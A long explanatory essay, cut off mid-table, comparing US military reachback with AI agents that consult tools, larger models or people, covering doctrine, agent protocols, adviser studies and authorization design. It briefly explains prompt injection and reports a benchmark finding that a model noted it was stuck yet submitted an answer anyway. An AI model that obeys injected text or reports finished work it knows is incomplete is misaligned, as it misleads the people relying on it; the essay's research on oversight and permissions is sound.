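# Reachback as a Model for AI Systems That Call for Outside Help: Authority, Security, Audit and Accountability

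## What reachback is, and what corresponds to it in AI systems

Reachback is the US military practice by which units in the field obtain analysis, expertise or services from organisations that have stayed at home. A squadron bombing targets abroad may rely on photographs interpreted by analysts in California, and contracting staff in the United States may buy supplies for a base in a war zone. Similarly, an AI system may now consult a larger model, outside software or a human expert in the middle of a task, then use the answer to continue. The armed forces have had since the 1990s to work out who may ask for such help and who is accountable for decisions based on it, while developers of AI systems face the same questions with much less experience.

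### The definition

The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines reachback as the process of obtaining products, services, applications, forces, equipment or material from "organizations that are not forward deployed", meaning those outside the area where the operation takes place. The entry comes from Joint Publication 3-30, the US services' shared doctrine (official guidance) on air operations.

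That edition dates from November 2021, and today's wording is hard to check because the full dictionary now requires a login with a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *DoD Terminology Program* page. But the same wording appears in a later manual, the U.S. Army's *Operational Terms*, which labels it as the Defense Department's definition and likewise traces it to Joint Publication 3-30. The definition is very probably still in force.

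The definition is broad enough to cover troops and spare parts as well as information. It does not specify who decides what to do with the help, because under the dictionary's drafting rules a definition should state what a term is and leave out how or why anyone uses it. Rules about authority have to come from elsewhere in doctrine.

### From Kosovo to a networked force

The early motives for reachback were practical. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reachback* (2000), U-2 spy planes over Kosovo during NATO's 1999 air war sent their pictures to a ground station in southern Italy, which relayed them by satellite to Beale Air Force Base in California. Analysts there refined the images so that commanders could choose targets from them, and sent them back to Europe, sometimes in less than 30 minutes. This meant that about 200 intelligence specialists did not have to move to Europe's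 overcrowded bases.

The Air Force wanted to use reachback more. During the same war, the staff of NATO's air operations centre at Vicenza in Italy had grown from 400 to more than 1,300, and proponents of reachback thought such forward posts could shrink from 1,500 people to about 300. A smaller staff needs fewer tents, gas masks and mess halls, which leaves room on cargo aircraft for bombs. At Osan in South Korea, within range of North Korean missiles, it also meant fewer people in danger. Some expertise was also scarce in any war zone. The best weather forecasts came from Nebraska and the airlift data from Illinois. But an exercise in 1999 had shown that the technology could not yet do what the Air Force wanted.

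The same reasons appear in the 2019 edition of *Joint Air Operations*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff publication behind the dictionary entry. It attributes the growth of "distributed operations" (a wider term for work that a force spreads over distant sites) to limits on staff in the theatre, concern for the safety of the force, and better communications. It also warns that everyone involved must understand who holds which authority.

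Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beyond Reachback* (2009) describes the five linked analysis centres that the Air Force had by the later years of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Analysts watched the feeds from drones and spy planes and talked by voice and chat room with commanders and with air controllers on the ground. The answer to a request for information was often already in the database. If it was not, a flight under way might collect it, or the air operations centre might divert an aircraft. Analysts often spoke to the person who needed the information to make sure the question was the right one.

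Colonel Kevin Wooton, who commanded the group at Beale, told the magazine that the word "reachback" had become "archaic". To him it suggested a passive rear that waits to be called. In his example, one of his crews learned from another source of a planned ambush on a convoy. The centre had a U-2 redirected to take a radar image of the road ahead, which showed fighters lying in wait. The analysts warned the drivers, who had not asked for help.

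The term stayed in use despite the criticism. A policy directive from the U.S. Air Force (2012) adopted reachback as a concept for its command-and-control forces. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) quotes newer doctrine that offers some cyber capabilities "via reachback" when time is short, and that also uses a counterpart term, "reach-forward". Wooton was right about the practice, but his example shows the limit of the concept more than it discredits it. Reachback is a process of *obtaining*, so somebody has to ask. An unrequested warning is therefore not reachback, and neither is a program that watches an AI agent and interrupts it.

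### Three kinds of support

Intelligence analysis, which centres at Beale and elsewhere provide, is the best-known kind of reachback. The forward unit receives an interpretation and acts on it.

Contracting differs in that the rear organisation does part of the job itself, which matters for distinguishing reachback from delegation. *Air Force Contingency Contracting* (Ausink, Werber and Chenoweth, 2011), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined whether staff outside Iraq and Afghanistan could buy for customers there. It drew on after-action reports, focus groups of contracting officers who had served in those countries, expert interviews and purchasing data. The study concluded that reachback might improve some of the work, because staff at home change less often, follow more standard processes and include people with higher-level skills, but that other causes of strain on contracting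 officers needed changes in policy.

As an example of reachback for technical advice, Air & Space Forces Magazine described a plan to equip medics with a portable detector for biological agents. A medic would put a fluid sample into the device, which would send data by satellite to a laboratory in the United States. The laboratory would reply within about four hours. Shipping the sample to a theatre hospital could take three days, during which a commander might have to keep troops in protective suits because of a false alarm.

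### AI agents and tool calls

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act on other systems. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The model can only write on its own, so developers surround it with ordinary software that gives it a goal, shows it the result of each step and lets it take the next one. An agent that handles a firm's invoices, for example, might read an invoice, look up the order, compare the amounts, and then pay the supplier or query the bill.

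An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for outside software to do something and return the result. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs that each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format, for example to convert 4,200 Swiss francs into euros. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The tool may be a calculator, a database, a form that appears on a person's screen or another AI model. If it is another model, the request contains a prompt, which is the text that model responds to.

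### The correspondence

An agent that asks for help in this way roughly corresponds to the forward unit. The table lists the matching roles and the main way each match is inexact.

| Military reachback | AI system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Forward unit | Caller, usually an AI agent | Soldiers can see the ground; an agent may know only the files and messages it has read |
| Rear organisation | Support provider: an external model, tool operator or person | The rear usually belongs to the same armed forces; a provider may be another company |
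| Request for information | Prompt or tool call | An analyst may phone back to clarify the question; most software answers the question as it stands |
| Commander | Person or firm that the agent serves | A commander follows the operation; a firm may never learn that its agent asked for help |

The motives for reachback apply only in part to AI systems. Running a model in a distant data centre does not make anyone safer. Scarce expertise does have a counterpart, and so, in a way, does the limited space on the cargo aircraft. A small model is cheap and quick to run, so a developer can use it for routine steps and pay for a larger one when a step is hard. Geography has no counterpart. "Forward deployed" describes a place, whereas the useful distinction for software is organisational, between what belongs to the system pursuing the task and what lies outside it. The Department of Defense's term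 for what lies inside is "organic", meaning equipment or personnel that form part of the unit itself.

The comparison is analytical and does not come from military doctrine. No established literature compares the two practices under the name "reachback". The nearest published work borrows from other military and organisational practices.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on research into human organisations to build a framework for handing tasks between AI agents and people. They borrow, for example, "span of control", the number of workers one manager can oversee, and "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in rank or skill so steep that it impedes communication and causes errors.

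Marshall (2026), a retired US Army officer, goes much further in *The Digital Battle Staff*, a self-published paper. He matches the numbered sections of a military staff to AI agents, with intelligence officers as research agents and operations officers as agents that carry out tasks, and argues that the military has already solved the problem of how to coordinate them. Some of his own evidence weakens this claim. He cites 180 experiments by researchers at Google and MIT in which teams of agents did 39% to 70% worse than single agents on tasks whose steps depend on one another. Even central coordination, the arrangement closest to military command, amplified errors 4.4 times. Marshall also summarises a 2025 report by Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, on the reverse problem of how to rebuild a military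 staff around AI agents.

Most of this work is about how a coordinator assigns tasks to the workers below it. Reachback instead starts with the party that is about to act and lacks something it needs.

### Delegation, approval and remote control

Reachback differs from similar arrangements in that the caller both decides what to do with the answer and carries out that decision, within whatever authority it already had.

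Delegation transfers a task and some authority to carry it out. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind define it as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. Under the U.S. Air Force's January 2025 doctrine, *Command and Control*, commanders who delegate tell subordinates the intent, what they must do and what they cannot do, and then expect them to use their authority fully. A photo analyst at Beale receives no such delegation. The Air Force's 2007 doctrine held that commanders may delegate authority but never responsibility for achieving the mission's objectives, whereas the DeepMind definition transfers responsibility too.

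In contracting reachback, the forward unit keeps its mission, but an officer at home decides on the purchase and signs the contract on the unit's behalf. It makes most sense to treat this as reachback for the mission and delegation for the purchase.

An agent that asks its user whether it may delete some files is asking for approval, and a yes changes what it is allowed to do. If it asks a database expert whether any program still needs those files, it is asking for information, and the answer doesn't change what it is allowed to do. The two are easy to confuse because the expert's "no, nothing needs them" sounds much like permission. Soldiers can likewise mistake an analyst's identification of a vehicle as a missile launcher for authorization to destroy it.

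In remote control, the distant party acts. The crew that flies a Predator drone from a ground station controls it remotely, while the analyst who interprets the drone's video for a controller near the fighting supplies reachback, even if analyst and crew share a chat room.

### Three cases at the boundary

The invoice agent's use of a calculator to convert currency could count as reachback under a literal reading of the dictionary definition, since the agent obtains a service and continues its own task. But a calculator exercises no judgement, its answer is easy to check, and the request reveals little. Tomašev and colleagues normally reserve "delegation" for tasks too complex for a subroutine (a small, self-contained piece of a program), though they note that even rudimentary outsourcing requires care. If the calculator is part of the agent's own software, it is organic equipment, like a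 soldier's compass. If another company supplies the exchange rate, the call is a minimal form of reachback, but the agent still depends on an outsider having the rate right.

A second opinion from a larger model is the clearest case. Suppose the agent finds a contract clause that may or may not allow a surcharge. It sends the clause and the invoice to the larger model, gets back a reading of the clause, and decides whether to pay. If it had told the larger model to settle the dispute with the supplier, that would have been delegation. If the agent adopts every answer it receives, the larger model is in effect making the decision, even if the design assigns it to the agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent's tendency to please and to follow instructions may make it reluctant to challenge a request. They are writing about agents that receive tasks, but an agent that receives advice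 from a more capable model seems open to the same weakness.

The last case is a person who takes over the controls. An automated car stops at confusing roadworks and contacts a member of staff off site. If she tells the car that it may treat the left-hand lane as open, and the car steers itself through, she has given remote assistance, which is a form of reachback. If she steers the car through herself, that is remote control, and the car is not acting on advice while she does it. The same employee might do both within a minute, so each act has to be classified separately, whatever her job is or the company calls the service.

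## How an AI system calls a model, a tool or a person during a task

Suppose the invoice agent has a bill for 4,200 Swiss francs from a supplier of machine parts, with an unexpected surcharge worth about $500. Before it pays or queries the bill, it can look up the order with a tool, ask a larger model how to read the contract, or ask someone in the purchasing department what the firm agreed with the supplier. These calls all work in much the same way. The agent sends out some text, and the reply joins its context, the running text that the model reads before it writes each step. The calls differ mainly in how much of the context leaves the system and how long the answer takes. Agents make all three kinds of call competently but are much worse at judging when to make them.

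### Tools

A model calls a tool when it cannot complete a step from its context. Here it has the order number but not the order. It calls a tool, say "find_order", with that number, and the program that holds the firm's orders returns a record of quantities, prices and delivery terms. With the record in its context, the model can compare the amounts. The call sends the order program only the order number, so no information about the surcharge leaves the system.

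The model processes the record as more text alongside its instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model mistakes words in such material for instructions.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that began at Anthropic, gives developers a common format for connecting agents to tools, so they no longer have to write a separate connection for each pairing. A program that offers tools (a server) lists them with the inputs each one takes, and the agent's software (the client) calls them by name. A permission token sent with the request can limit what the server will do.

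The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its main change is that every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can handle it without stored data from earlier requests. If a job spans several requests, the server issues a label that the model passes back with the next call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. This figure shows how widely developers have adopted the standard, but it is a poor guide to how often agents use it.

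A tool may also need more information during a call, such as which account to charge for a payment. In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the server could send the client a request while still handling the client's first one. The protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that the 2026 version ends this. The server now returns its questions instead of a result, and the client resends the original call with the answers.

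Requests for approval use the same route. Supabase, a database company, plans to use it to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The format alone does not distinguish a confirmation, which gives permission, from an account number, which gives information, because both arrive as responses to a tool's request.

### Other agents

The firm's agent might contact the supplier's agent to check whether the parts went by express freight. The usual standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and which reached its first stable version in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back it, and companies already use it in supply chains and financial services.

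*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how one agent calls another. The calling agent first fetches an "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists what the remote agent can do, how to reach it and how a caller can prove its identity. The caller then sends a message. The remote agent normally opens a task with its own number, and the caller follows the task through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". If the remote agent needs more input, the task moves to "input required" and waits. The remote agent returns the result, such as a shipping record, as an "artifact" that the caller's software can add to the caller's context. The caller never sees the remote agent's tools, memory or plan.

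A2A's designers built it for delegation, and most of this machinery supports that use. But the remote agent may also answer a request that takes little work with a single message, without opening a task. Asking the supplier's agent for the shipping method is reachback, while asking it to correct and reissue the bill is delegation. By default, the caller waits until the task finishes or pauses. Ghumare notes that this suits an answer that takes five seconds but not a research job that takes twenty minutes.

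### Larger models

A developer with a cheap model and an expensive one can use routing, in which a program reads the input, such as an invoice, and chooses one of the models before work starts. In a cascade, the cheap model does the task first, and a check on its finished answer determines whether the expensive model should redo it. In reachback, the cheap model stays in charge of the task and consults the expensive model partway through as an adviser. Routing and cascades don't count as reachback because neither helps the cheap model with its own work.

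Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes one such call. The cheap model, or "executor", calls a tool named "advisor" with an empty input. Anthropic's servers then give the adviser the executor's full transcript: the developer's instructions, the list of tools, earlier messages and results, and whatever the executor has written so far in that turn. The adviser has no tools. The servers insert its advice, usually 400–700 tokens (words or pieces of words), into the executor's context. If the adviser is overloaded or too slow, the executor receives an error code and continues without advice.

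In the surcharge case, the adviser would receive the contract, the invoice, the order and everything else in the transcript. The executor does not have to frame the question well, or even identify it. But it sends out far more than the adviser needs to answer the question, and running the expensive model on all of it costs money.

### Minions: a large model that never reads the document

In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that expense. They gave a long document to a small model that can run on a laptop, and had it work with GPT-4o, a large cloud model that received the question but not the document. They tested two protocols on questions about company filings, patients' medical records and scientific papers.

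In the first, called Minion, the models chatted until the large one gave a final answer. With Llama-8B as the small model, this cut the cost of the large model by a factor of 30.4 and kept 87% of the accuracy GPT-4o achieved when it read everything itself. The chats went wrong because GPT-4o tended to give complicated instructions about long texts, and the small model handled both poorly.

The second protocol, MinionS, breaks the work up:

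1. The large model writes a short program that divides the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with one simple instruction, such as to extract total revenue for 2015, or abstain if the figure is absent.
2. The small model carries out these jobs in parallel on the laptop, and the software discards the abstentions.
3. The large model reads the remaining answers and either gives a final answer or writes another round of jobs.

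This kept 97.9% of the accuracy and cut the cost by a factor of 5.7.

Those percentages slightly overstate what the two methods contribute, because Llama-8B could answer many questions unaided. Alone it got 44.4% right, against 72.4% for GPT-4o. The chat reached 63.0% and MinionS 70.9%, so of the accuracy that the large model adds, the chat kept about two-thirds and MinionS about 95%, which is still an excellent result. However, the cost figures exclude computing on the laptop, and Narayan and colleagues did not measure delay in practice. In the cases they analysed, they put it at up to five times that of the large model alone.

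Minions is also an unusual form of reachback. The small model holds the evidence, as a forward unit does, but the large model directs the work and gives the final answer. In the military example, the squadron ran the operation and the analysts in California answered its questions.

### Do advisers pay for themselves?

Anthropic's own tests in April 2026, reported in *The advisor strategy* (2026), suggested that smaller models can do better when they consult a larger one. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a set of programming problems with the larger Opus 4.6 as adviser, at 11.9% lower cost per task. The two runs also differed in their reasoning settings and instructions, so the adviser may not account for all of the improvement. The smaller Haiku 4.5 gained much more, rising from 19.7% to 41.2% on hard web searches, though Sonnet alone still scored higher.

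*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. It pairs a cheap Gemini model with a stronger one and adds a small controller, ARIA, that decides when the cheap model should consult the stronger one. The decision depends on how far the task has gone (four stages), the state of the latest output (none yet, clean or error) and whether the stronger model has already given advice, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations. Each training run was scored as Y − κN, where Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if not, N is the number of consultations and κ is a small penalty for each. ARIA learned in which situations a consultation tends to raise the score.

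The table shows results on 50 repairs to real software, averaged over three runs. The router is the published system RouteLLM, and the two cascades are FrugalGPT and AutoMix.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Router (RouteLLM) | 30.0% | $25.03 |
| Cascade (FrugalGPT) | 31.3% | $22.61 |
| Cascade in which the cheap model checks itself (AutoMix) | 52.0% | $59.68 |
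| Adviser, consulted when the agent system's own model chooses | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Adviser, consulted at random | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Adviser, consulted by fixed rules | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| Adviser, consulted when ARIA chooses | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Strong model alone | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two models for less than half the price of the strong model. AutoMix solved slightly more tasks but cost more than using the strong model throughout.

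Most of ARIA's advantage came from timing. Consulting at random times used nearly as many calls, 2.53 per task against ARIA's 2.78, but solved 20 percentage points fewer tasks. When the agent system's own model decided when to consult, it made only 0.41 calls per task, 77% of them in the final third of the work. Anthropic found something similar with its own models. A reminder to consult the adviser raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points. But where the executor would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the executor had not yet gathered enough information for the adviser to use.

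The cheap model sometimes ignored advice even when it was well timed. Of the software repairs that still failed under ARIA, 58% failed mainly because the model had ignored relevant advice. In a customer-service test, however, it ignored advice in under 7% of cases.

These figures may not generalise far. Sowietzki and colleagues tested a single pair of models, and on a more varied set of command-line tasks ARIA did no better than the fixed rules. They also ran the strong model only at high effort, a setting that makes it reason at length. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, points out that a stronger model at low effort can cost less than a weaker one at high effort. He adds that the discount for text a model has already processed applies only to that model, so a second model has to process the transcript afresh. By contrast, *Hindsight Structured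 Advice Distillation* (2026) compared using a specially trained adviser with raising the executor's effort on a test of financial questions. Advice added 23% to the cost of each question, but the advised agent was still 37% cheaper than the high-effort version and scored higher. A developer should therefore try one model at several effort levels before building a system out of two.

### People

Neither model has access to what the purchasing department agreed by telephone, so developers give the agent a tool that sends questions to a person. The agent writes the question, perhaps "Did we agree to an express surcharge on this order?", and the software shows it on the buyer's screen. The task pauses until the buyer replies, which may take a minute or a weekend. The software then adds the reply to the agent's context, as it did with the order record. Robotaxi companies use a similar arrangement,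 with staff available around the clock.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a Scale AI study by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tested whether agents ask a person for missing information when they should. The researchers removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agents could ask questions through a tool named "ask_human", with another language model playing the person. That model supplied a missing fact if the question was about that fact, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

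Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given every fact in advance. When it had to ask, it solved 39.3%, the best result. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks.

The collapse is so large partly because the test fails an agent that finds three missing facts out of four. A fairer measure is the share of missing facts that each model asked about, which was still low, at 14% to 61% on the database tasks and 24% to 36% on the programming tasks. Because an agent can find every gap by asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues also counted how many questions were relevant, and found that at best roughly half were.

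The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Most gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude had the task description but could not inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A rule requiring an agent to ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss most gaps.

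Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding each useful question, penalising each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about when to ask.

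The models in that study date from early 2026, but later ones show a related weakness. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action such as permanently deleting a file. A model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks in which the models had to use simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when doing the task than when judging the proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

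The three students who labelled the scenarios disagreed too often to settle how much asking is right, but the drop appears within each model and does not depend on their labels. A firm therefore cannot learn how often its agent will ask by putting hypothetical cases to it. In a separate test, Pochampally stated the rules explicitly to three of the models, which followed them almost perfectly.

### When a call is worth its cost

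A simple rule covers all these calls. The agent should call when

(success rate with help − success rate alone) × value at stake > cost of the call + cost of delay.

Suppose the agent handles unexpected surcharges correctly 80% of the time alone and 92% of the time with help from a contracts specialist. A wrong decision costs the firm $500. The specialist's fee is $5, and the wait costs $20 because the firm loses part of a discount for early payment. Help saves the firm an average of (0.92 − 0.80) × $500 = $60 and costs $25. The agent should therefore call the specialist, which gains the firm $35 on average.

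Now suppose the agent wrongly estimates its own success rate at 95%. It then calculates the value of help as (0.92 − 0.95) × $500 = −$15, so it does not call the specialist. It would not call even if help were free and instant, and raising the stake to $50,000 would only increase the apparent loss. The firm forgoes $35 on every such invoice.

A smaller error would have the same effect. The call breaks even when the agent's own success rate is 0.92 − $25/$500 = 0.87, so an agent that believes it succeeds 88% of the time will also carry on alone. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand the rest of a job to a larger one. The threshold is higher earlier in the job, because handing over also saves the computing that the small model would still have to do. Shaikh proves that the loss from bad decisions depends on how far the model's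 estimate of its own success is from the truth, and concludes that developers gain more from better estimates than from cleverer rules for using them.

The success rate "with help" needs the same care, because it is the agent's success rate after reading the answer, which is lower than the specialist's own rate if the agent sometimes ignores advice. If the agent ignored half the answers at random, its rate with help would be 86%, and the call would be worth $30, barely more than it costs. The rule also leaves out what the request reveals to outsiders and the option of working a little longer, then calling with a better idea of the problem.

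The firm can judge the agent's ability by its past results, much as ARIA does, rather than by the agent's own estimate. If the agent handled 160 of its last 200 unexpected surcharges correctly, its success rate is 80%. With that figure the firm can work out in advance that help is worth paying for whenever more than about $208 is at stake ($25 ÷ 0.12), and can instruct the agent to ask about any unexpected surcharge above that amount. Pochampally's results suggest that current models would follow such an instruction far more reliably than they would decide for themselves when to ask.

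## Authority: who may ask, who may answer and who decides

A firm that tells its agent when to ask for help must also decide whom the agent may ask, whose request comes first when the helper is busy, and what the agent may do with the answer. The US armed forces decide these matters in written orders before an operation begins. Developers of AI agents often leave them to whatever logins and permissions the agent has.

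### Supported and supporting commanders

Under US joint doctrine, a commander can set up a support relationship, ordering one subordinate to aid another without putting either under the other's full control. The supported commander, who receives the help, gives general direction by setting the objectives, priorities and timing. The supporting commander chooses the people and methods. An air commander supported by the analysts in California could tell them which bridge to study first and that the answer must arrive before a 4 a.m. take-off, but could not choose which analyst did the work.

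Doctrine recognises four types of support. The right-hand column applies each of them to reachback.

| Type | What the supporting unit does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| General | Helps the supported force as a whole and no particular part of it | A weather centre in Nebraska issues forecasts for a whole air campaign |
| Direct | Helps one specific force and may answer its requests directly | An analysis crew takes questions straight from one brigade |
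| Close | Acts against targets so near the supported force that the two must coordinate in detail | An analyst describes live drone video to an air controller as aircraft attack nearby |
| Mutual | Helps another unit that also helps it, because of their tasks, positions and abilities | Two analysis centres cover for each other when one loses its feeds |

Close support fits reachback least well because it usually involves forces that are near each other. Most commercial AI models work like general support, since the provider serves every customer and has no duty to attend to any one agent.

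The order that creates the support relationship should state the priority of the work. If two brigades want the same analysts, neither can gain priority by asking more urgently. If the supporting commander cannot meet the need, the question goes back to the senior commander who gave the order.

RAND's 2011 study of contracting describes what can happen without such an order. The job of the 20th Contracting Squadron at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina was to buy for the fighter wing there. In about 2004 it also began buying for US air forces in the Middle East, partly because some of its members had worked with those forces' headquarters. The money it committed rose from about $44 million in 2003 to $136 million in 2004 and $167 million in 2008, 80% of it for the Middle East. The squadron received no extra staff. Its leaders decided that it could no longer serve its own wing properly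 and ended the arrangement in October 2008.

Contracting officers told RAND they feared that staff at home would tend to put their local boss's needs first unless a formal agreement prevented it. The Army's reachback office at Rock Island, Illinois, had an agreement with the contracting command for Iraq and Afghanistan from January 2009. The office stayed outside that command's formal control, but its liaison staff in the theatre helped choose which contracts to send to Illinois.

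### Permission to talk

A support relationship links two commanders, but the person with the question may be a captain several levels down. Under doctrine, a commander can therefore grant "direct liaison authorized", which allows a subordinate to consult or coordinate directly with another organisation. The subordinate must keep the commander informed and gains no authority to command anyone.

An officer who uses this authority to ask an analyst about a suspected missile launcher receives only information. The commander decides whether to attack, even if the analyst is certain or outranks the officer who asked.

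AI systems rarely have an equivalent of direct liaison. An agent with access to a larger model can usually ask it about anything. A developer could copy the military rule with little effort by listing the providers an agent may consult, the subjects it may raise with each, and the calls it must report.

### Who can bind the government

In contracting reachback, the distant expert does more than advise, so the division of authority has to be exact. A US contracting officer's power to spend public money comes from a written warrant, not from rank, and the warrant states how far that power extends.

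Suppose a captain without a contracting warrant asks a local trader for ten truckloads of gravel, promising that the Army will pay, and the trader delivers them. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, this is an unauthorized commitment, an agreement that doesn't bind the government solely because the person who made it lacked the authority. An official with the necessary power can ratify it if, among other conditions, the government received the benefit, the price was fair, and the money was available when the commitment was made. Otherwise the trader may go unpaid. Sellers are therefore responsible for checking a buyer's authority, which they can do by asking to see the warrant.

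RAND used 236 after-action reports, 11 focus groups and purchasing records to estimate how much of this work could move home. The Air Force was short of contracting officers. The number deployed had risen from 134 in 2004 to 280 in 2008, and they spent six months abroad for every six at home.

In the 2008 financial year, about 255 officers in the joint command for Iraq and Afghanistan handled 41,433 contract actions worth $7.5 billion, or about 162 actions and $29 million per officer. Contracts above $1 million, the best candidates for reachback, made up 79% of the money but only 15% of the actions. Moving them home would save about 205 posts if workload is measured in dollars, but about 40 if it is measured in actions.

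RAND added the lower estimates for four categories of purchase and found that reachback could cut 116 deployed posts. A cut of 95 would have been enough to give officers a year at home for every six months away. But the true number was probably smaller than 116 because the categories overlap. A large order of computers, for example, counts as both a large contract and a commodity purchase. An earlier commission on Army contracting had opposed more reachback, arguing that staff at home lacked timely contact with the troops, but RAND pointed out that the commission gave no data for this.

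The offices that already used reachback divided authority consistently. The Air Force's engineering centre in Texas, for example, had eight or nine project managers in the theatre, but none of its staff in Iraq held a warrant. Officials in the Gulf region alone decided whether a police station was needed and whether the centre should build it. Only a warranted officer in Texas could commit the government and decide on what terms.

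In practice, these roles were harder to keep separate. Officers in the theatre told RAND that troops brought them problems with contracts that other offices managed, simply because the officers were the nearest experts. Some officers also wrote the troops' statements of need, although this was the customer's job. An expert who writes a request and then approves it decides both what is needed and whether to approve it.

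The armed forces also let some soldiers without warrants, known as field ordering officers, make small purchases of up to $2,500 each. A contracting officer checked the purchases afterwards. One contracting officer was responsible for more than 500 of these soldiers. At remote bases in Afghanistan, many came in for checks only when their money ran low, so they could repeat a mistake several times before a check. The limit on each purchase did not give the contracting officer timely control over total spending.

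### Reach-forward

Commanders can also use the link over which a unit asks for help to send it orders. *Reach-Forward* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) uses the term in its title to describe a distant commander directing a tactical event in real time over reachback communications.

During the war in Afghanistan, General Tommy Franks ran the campaign from Florida while his air commander worked in south Asia. Franks's headquarters received drone video and aircraft positions, and he or his senior staff often approved or refused individual strikes. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to personally approve any strike on newly spotted targets thought to include senior Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders. According to press reports from early in the war, approval to strike a compound thought to shelter Taliban leader Mullah Omar came after he had left. Franks conceded that his forces may have watched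 one convoy near Kandahar for three and a half hours before attacking it.

Although joint doctrine favours delegating tactical control, it allowed Franks, as theatre commander, to keep it. But his staff in Florida had a better view of the target than of the rest of the campaign. Brigadier General Randall Gelwix, who had directed shifts at the air operations centre during the Kosovo war, explained that a commander cannot simply delay a strike by 90 minutes to wait for better weather, because the tankers that refuel the bombers are already due to fly the next day and need four and a half hours to arrive from England.

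There was also good reason for caution. Aid convoys used the same Afghan roads as the Taliban, and Franks said his forces took care not to bomb the convoys. In Kosovo, the operations centre had withheld permission for a strike because drone video showed a farm tractor beside an armoured vehicle. The magazine belongs to an association that champions the Air Force. It describes the strikes airmen lost but does not estimate how many civilians the delays may have saved, so its evidence cannot settle whether Franks made too many decisions himself. It does make a strong case that he was deciding without information his air commander had.

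A manager who approves an AI agent's payments on a phone is in a similar position, with the final say but only a partial view of the situation. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests start to approve them mechanically. They recommend asking only at points that matter. Each request should show the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced the action, and should let the person narrow the permission as well as grant or refuse it.

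### What an agent's permission consists of

An AI agent has no rank or warrant. In practice, it can do whatever its credentials allow. A credential is a password, key or digital token that a service accepts as proof of permission.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit delegation. Delegation is implicit when the agent infers its authority from an instruction such as "triage these tickets", and explicit when the system produces an object, such as a token, that records the permission. Delegation can also be scoped, with limits on actions, data, time and onward delegation, or unscoped. The safest combination is explicit and scoped. An agent given the instruction "book me a flight" and the login for the company credit card has implicit, unscoped authority.

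Most services that support delegated access use OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where users allow an app to read their files. An OAuth permission can limit an agent to reading files or sending email. It normally does not record what task the email is for, who may receive it, or that the permission ends with the task. A contracting officer's warrant is no more specific about purpose, but the officer is a trained person who can lose her job for misusing it.

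Surapani and colleagues argue that the model should never decide whether its own action is permitted. The model proposes a tool call, and separate software checks the call against the rules before it runs. Training can make a model propose fewer forbidden actions, but it can't guarantee that the model proposes none, because the model also reads text from strangers. Like the commander in the missile-launcher example, the checking software can refuse however confident the model is.

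### One flight, three agents

Suppose an engineer at the firm with the disputed surcharge needs to visit the supplier in Zurich. She asks the firm's AI travel agent to book one economy seat from Chicago on 12 March for at most $900. The travel agent hands the job to a booking agent that specialises in airline websites, and the booking agent hands the payment to a payment agent. At each handoff, the agent should pass on a narrower permission than the one it received.

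| Agent | What it may do | How much it may spend | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | Read the engineer's calendar for that week; arrange one economy seat from Chicago to Zurich on 12 March | Up to $900 | End of the day |
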